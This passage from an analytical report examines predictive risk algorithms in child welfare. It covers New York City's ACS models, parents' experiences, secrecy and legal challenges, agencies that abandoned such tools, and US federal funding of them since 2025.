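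Satisfaction surveys and estimates of time saved are poor substitutes for measuring turnover. Field training made investigators more satisfied but had no detectable effect on how many left. Saving time may not reduce a caseworker's workload, either. If a tool saves four hours of a 40-hour week for a caseworker with 15 families, and managers respond by adding one or two families, the caseworker is as busy as before and responsible for more children. Checking the tool's drafts also takes time, which an agency will miss if it counts only the minutes saved on typing.

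These tools might do more to limit the harm of turnover than to prevent turnover itself. A new caseworker who has read a good summary of the file doesn't have to ask a teenager to explain again why she came into care. But a mistake in the summary could do lasting damage, because the colleague who would have noticed it has left.

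## Families' accounts and the public record: secrecy, legal challenge and withdrawn tools

Parents could often spot mistakes in a caseworker's file, or in the data behind a risk score, if the agency let them see it. In New York City and Allegheny County, parents do not see their scores, and many never learn that the agency uses them. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how investigations affect families than of what the scores add to those effects. Secrecy also limits what parents can challenge in court.

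### New York City's six models

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) investigates alleged maltreatment in New York City. City law requires it to disclose its algorithmic tools every year, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists six. Four of them concern families receiving preventive services, such as counselling, which are meant to keep children out of foster care.

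| Tool and first use | What it predicts | When it runs | What ACS does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-harm model (2018) | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Day 10 of an investigation | Reviews the highest-ranked cases |
| Prevention Score Card (2021) | Confirmed maltreatment within 24 months | Day 10 of services | Groups service providers by the risk of their families, so that it can compare them fairly |
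| Housing Prioritization (2023) | An application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Day 14 of services | Helps choose families for 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection (2024) | Number of open investigations in each borough | Quarterly | Decides where to send new staff |
| Service Utilization Model (2025) | Confirmed maltreatment within 24 months | Towards the end of services | Looks for low-risk families who have been in services a long time |
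| Family Team Conference Model (2025) | Confirmed maltreatment within 24 months | About 100 days into services | Sends specialists to planning meetings with the highest-ranked families |

Most of the criticism concerns the severe-harm model. It gives each investigation the score of its highest-risk child, and a quality assurance unit reviews roughly the 3,000 highest-scoring of about 50,000 investigations a year. According to the city, reviewers look for gaps in documentation or practice and ask the field office to fix them. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, though a reviewer who knows how ACS selects cases can guess that it was high.

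The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes a more forceful review, in which a senior specialist may call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the algorithm has flagged a case. Staff still make every decision about the family, but a flag can lead to more questions and visits.

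The Markup obtained an internal audit of the model through a public records request. At the time of the audit, the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, a carer's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) adds whether a parent was abused as a child and how the family manages its money. Defector also repeats that the model was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014, but ACS has since retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The city's disclosure doesn't list the model's variables, so outsiders can't check whether it still uses neighbourhood.

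ACS's auditors wrote that predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is rare. They also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's old criteria, such as a child under one or a carer who abused drugs. That is a fair reason to prefer the model if ACS can review only 3,000 cases. But the auditors acknowledged that the model's data probably contained some bias, and a better ranking is useful only if the reviews do some good.

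ACS has not studied whether they do. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that such an experiment was not feasible. This is hard to accept, because Northampton County ran a very similar experiment with its supervisors. ACS could also compare investigations ranked just above the cut-off for review with those just below it, because the two groups should carry almost the same risk.

ACS also does not say in its published account of the testing whether any family appears in both the training and the test data for the severe-harm model. It states that none does for the housing and family conference models. The omission matters because splitting siblings between the two sets probably inflated the accuracy of an early Allegheny model.

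### What New York parents say

*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) presents the main study of parents affected by these models. Washington, a doctoral candidate at the City University of New York, analysed more than 1,200 pages of records and interviewed Black parents three times each. The conference abstract reports 39 interviews with 12 parents, while the essay *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) reports 36 with 13. Three interviews each would make 36 for 12 parents and 39 for 13, so the figures have probably been swapped.

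One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, went to the police in 2023 to report that her baby's father had assaulted her. An officer called the child abuse hotline. ACS workers arrived at her flat that night and told her to undress her three-month-old son so they could inspect him. "I felt like I was being judged by everybody," she said. Investigators did not substantiate the allegation, but ACS still referred her to preventive services, which she found worse than useless.

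The severe-harm model can't have caused that first visit, because the law requires ACS to investigate reports it receives and the model runs only on the tenth day of an investigation. Only two of the parents knew that ACS used algorithms. When parents told Washington that they could feel the effects of algorithmic judgement in their dealings with caseworkers, they may have been describing ordinary investigations. The study had no comparison group and no access to individual scores, so it can't separate the effects of the algorithms from those of an ordinary investigation.

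Parents' accounts help show where the data come from. Kassy signed a release for her son's medical records because she wanted the caseworkers to leave. Another mother, Kaye, accepted preventive services after ACS offered her a choice of services, services under court supervision, or removal of her child. The model of repeat maltreatment that Washington examined used more than 260 data points, including at least 70 from a family assessment that caseworkers fill in during services and at least 21 on enrolment in therapy programmes. A parent who accepts help under pressure therefore supplies data for later scores, although the records Washington describes do not establish whether those data raise or lower the scores.

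Several parents reported a benefit from being flagged, saying it had moved them up the queue for public housing. This is plausible because ACS uses a model to help allocate vouchers. Washington sees this as a troubling link between help and surveillance. A family facing eviction might reasonably accept that link, but only if it knew about it.

Parents who spoke to journalists worried most about records that never expire. Jasmine Mitchell went through two investigations, both unfounded, and blames the calls on an ex-boyfriend and a business partner. "I'm still in the database," she told The Markup. Karlena Hamblin grew up in foster care and later lost her son to it after seeking psychiatric treatment. She believes her own childhood in care has counted against her. Neither woman knows whether the algorithm flagged her family, so their stories can't show that it treated them unfairly. But a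 model that counts calls, mental illness and earlier contact with ACS will pick up histories like theirs.

### Workshops on whether to use the tools at all

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents who had been through the system, and 20 worked for a child welfare agency or had trained in child social work, with some overlap. The researchers explained how predictive risk models work, led an hour's discussion, and then asked participants for their own ideas.

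Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current models would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions. Participants expected the models to bring more families under surveillance, and workers feared extra blame if they disagreed with a score. One participant argued that six open cases on a family's record mean the agency failed to help six times, so the data measure the agency as much as the parents.

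Many participants proposed other uses for data, such as evaluating caseworkers, foster homes and services, or building a tool to advise teachers and doctors when not to call the hotline. Some wanted to use models to direct money, childcare or housing to families, though others feared this would only widen surveillance. Participants also asked for smaller caseloads, better training and closer supervision of new workers. A minority thought models could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

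These results are weak evidence of how common such views are. Stapleton and colleagues recruited partly through an organisation for affected parents and partly by asking contacts to pass on the invitation, and most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Only one participant was a former foster youth, and only one was an adoptee. This gap is serious because someone whom an agency left in a dangerous home might judge a missed warning very differently from a parent who went through a needless investigation. The researchers acknowledge the gap and openly argue against current models.

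### What a family can contest

A parent can contest a removal in court, where a judge hears evidence from both sides, but the earlier decision to investigate involves no hearing and is much harder to contest. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services told The Markup that nothing in the evidence New York City's Administration for Children's Services gives parents' lawyers suggests the use of a predictive tool.

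Allegheny County also keeps its scores from families and their lawyers. When a judge demanded a family's score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings, according to a 2022 Associated Press investigation. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, worries that parents who saw their scores might stop seeking services. Two Colorado counties took the opposite view in 2022. Douglas County said it would give families their scores on request, and Larimer County, which was still testing its tool, planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a Larimer manager, called withholding scores unethical.

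The county's concern about judges is reasonable, since lawyers in Trail's experiment became more willing to take a hypothetical child into custody when they saw a high score. This justifies barring the score as evidence of danger, but not hiding it from the parent. A parent's lawyer could see the score and the records behind it, and correct any that were wrong, without the judge seeing either. During Allegheny's software fault, families had no such chance to discover that the county had given them the wrong score.

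New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require state and local agencies to complete a civil rights audit before using an automated tool, notify the people affected and let them contest the decision. Jennifer Gutiérrez, a city council member, has proposed that outside teams oversee such tools. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that ACS's tool offers families no due process. ACS replies that the tool only selects cases for review. By that reasoning, families would have nothing to contest until a person acted on the review, after the extra scrutiny had already happened.

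Families may also be able to challenge these tools under disability law. In autumn 2022 several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST. Two sources said that Justice Department lawyers had urged them to do so, according to an Associated Press story carried by WESA (2023). *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (*Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, 2023) reported that the concern was possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The Associated Press had interviewed Andrew and Lauren Hackney, parents with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter the county had placed in foster care. They feared that their disabilities had counted against them in the tool's score, but they could not find out without the score.

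The department does not appear to have published any finding, settlement or notice that it has closed the inquiry. The complaints show that federal lawyers took the concern seriously, but they do not establish that the AFST broke the law.

In a case that did not involve an algorithm, the Justice Department (2024) found that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against people with disabilities, in one instance because its concerns about a mother were based on stereotypes rather than specific things she had done. A parent might make the same argument about a score that rises because she once used mental health services, as the ACLU found that some AFST scores did. Allegheny County could answer that the score only prompts an investigation, in which a caseworker assesses her as an individual. The parent would also have to show that her treatment history affected the county's decision,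 which is difficult without access to the score.

### Why agencies dropped their tools

Illinois abandoned its version of Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback in December 2017. Beverly Walker, then head of the state's child welfare agency, said it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The software had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, but had failed to flag some children who died. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 3,600 of the children would have died or been seriously injured. Stapleton and colleagues report that agencies have dropped many commercial tools because they had high error rates and the companies kept their methods secret.

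In 2018, Oregon introduced a statewide hotline tool modelled on Allegheny's, and it did not share the scores with families. In May 2022, weeks after the Carnegie Mellon findings on Allegheny became public, officials told staff that the state would stop using the tool at the end of June to reduce disparities in who was investigated. Oregon replaced it with SDM, so staff still had a tool to guide their decisions.

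California tested a hotline model for three years starting in 2016, then dropped it. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup. Los Angeles County began piloting a different tool in 2021, reported no increase in racial bias, and adopted it permanently in 2024. The two decisions are compatible, since a model might be a poor guide to whom to investigate and still help supervisors decide which open investigations to check.

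New Zealand's government stopped a study of a predictive model before it began. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues had built a prototype that used national records to predict whether officials would confirm maltreatment of a child by age five. In 2015 officials proposed scoring about 60,000 newborns and checking two years later whether the predictions were correct, without acting on the scores in the meantime. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, refused, writing, "These are children, not lab rats." Emily Keddell separately warned that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families.

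Nobody knew whether the scores were good enough to identify children in danger. If they were, Tolley's objection is a strong one, because officials would have watched some of those children come to harm, although the children would have received the same services as everyone else. An agency that acts on its scores from the start avoids this ethical problem but makes the model's accuracy much harder to measure, as Allegheny's developers found.

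What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, tested its models before anyone used them. It built them for four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would escalate, and reported in 2020 that none had met the standard it had set in advance. Setting the standard first made a poor result harder to explain away. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong. Under Allegheny's high-risk rule, slightly more than half of the warnings are wrong, and the rule misses a little under half of the referrals that end in removal. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is loose, but the English models' main weakness seems to have been how many children they missed.

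### The federal push since 2025

President Trump signed the executive order *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025) on 13 November 2025. It gave the health secretary 180 days to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children, and direct federal money. The clause on these tools does not mention screening referrals or predicting maltreatment.

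In December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency responsible for child welfare, held a roundtable on predictive risk models with 21 state and local agencies (StateScoop, *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*). In March 2026 it published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (Administration for Children and Families, 2026), which recommends such models as a way to make decisions more accurate and consistent. In May it offered $6 million for pilots.

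The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) invites projects on hotline screening, flagging high-risk investigations, foster homes and staff workloads. Grantees must involve families in design and oversight, monitor the model over time and consider when workers may override it. Involving some families in design is worthwhile, but it does not ensure that a parent is told when the agency has scored her.

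StateScoop reports that in August ACF chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for three years. Indiana's project is about matching children with foster families, which is closer to the wording of the executive order than a hotline score would be.

Idaho had planned a statewide system for March 2026, with risk scores at intake and during supervision, and software that maps family relationships. Lance McCleve, the official in charge, told StateScoop that the state hoped to steer families towards prevention and reduce repeated reports. The North Carolina legislature's website carries a *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* that also appears on the site of FREOPP (2026), a think tank that campaigns for the models.

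Supporters point to the limits of human judgement. Dalton told StateScoop that "the gut isn't just that good at this". FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026) argues that agencies already hold the warning signs, such as earlier screened-out reports and emergency room visits, but can't bring them together quickly enough. FREOPP also notes that after a child's death, reviewers far too often find that the agency had prior contact with the family.

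That pattern is real, but it makes deaths seem more predictable than they are. Suppose 60% of children who die from maltreatment had an earlier referral, compared with 20% of all children. With 2.5 maltreatment deaths a year per 100,000 children, about one in 13,000 children with an earlier referral would die from maltreatment each year. Combining several warning signs improves prediction, but even the best models produce many false alarms for outcomes far more common than death.

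The FAQ also claims early users have reported fewer re-referrals, injuries, deaths and disparities. Northampton's trial supports the claim about re-referrals, Colorado's trial supports the one about injuries, and Allegheny's before-and-after study supports the one about disparities. None of them found fewer deaths, but deaths are too rare for studies of this size to detect a reduction.

ACF argues that scores will help agencies divert low-risk families, which would free foster homes for children who need them. Agencies could use scores this way, but none of the three randomised trials reported a fall in foster care entries, and in Northampton more of the highest-scoring children were removed. Jason Baron, who led that trial, told StateScoop that its scores predict removal within two years, so the extra removals are not evidence that the model identified children in danger.

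Opponents think the money is going to the wrong problem. A United Nations report described by StateScoop found that more than 75% of American children in foster care had been removed over alleged neglect, often linked to poor housing, hunger or lack of medical care. It criticised tools that use surveillance data to identify such families. Stevie Glaberson, a former family defence lawyer quoted by Defector, argues that child welfare data will always reflect bias over race, poverty and disability. The objection about money seems stronger to me, because a model's bias can be measured and sometimes reduced, but a less biased score still doesn't provide housing, food or medical care.

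The grant terms may make that measurement harder. As far as the law allows, they bar grantees from spending the money on "DEI- or DEIA-related research" (diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility). An agency might reasonably wonder whether this covers checking a model's error rates by race or disability. The FAQ recommends testing models across demographic groups, so a state that followed that advice might have to pay for the tests with its own money.
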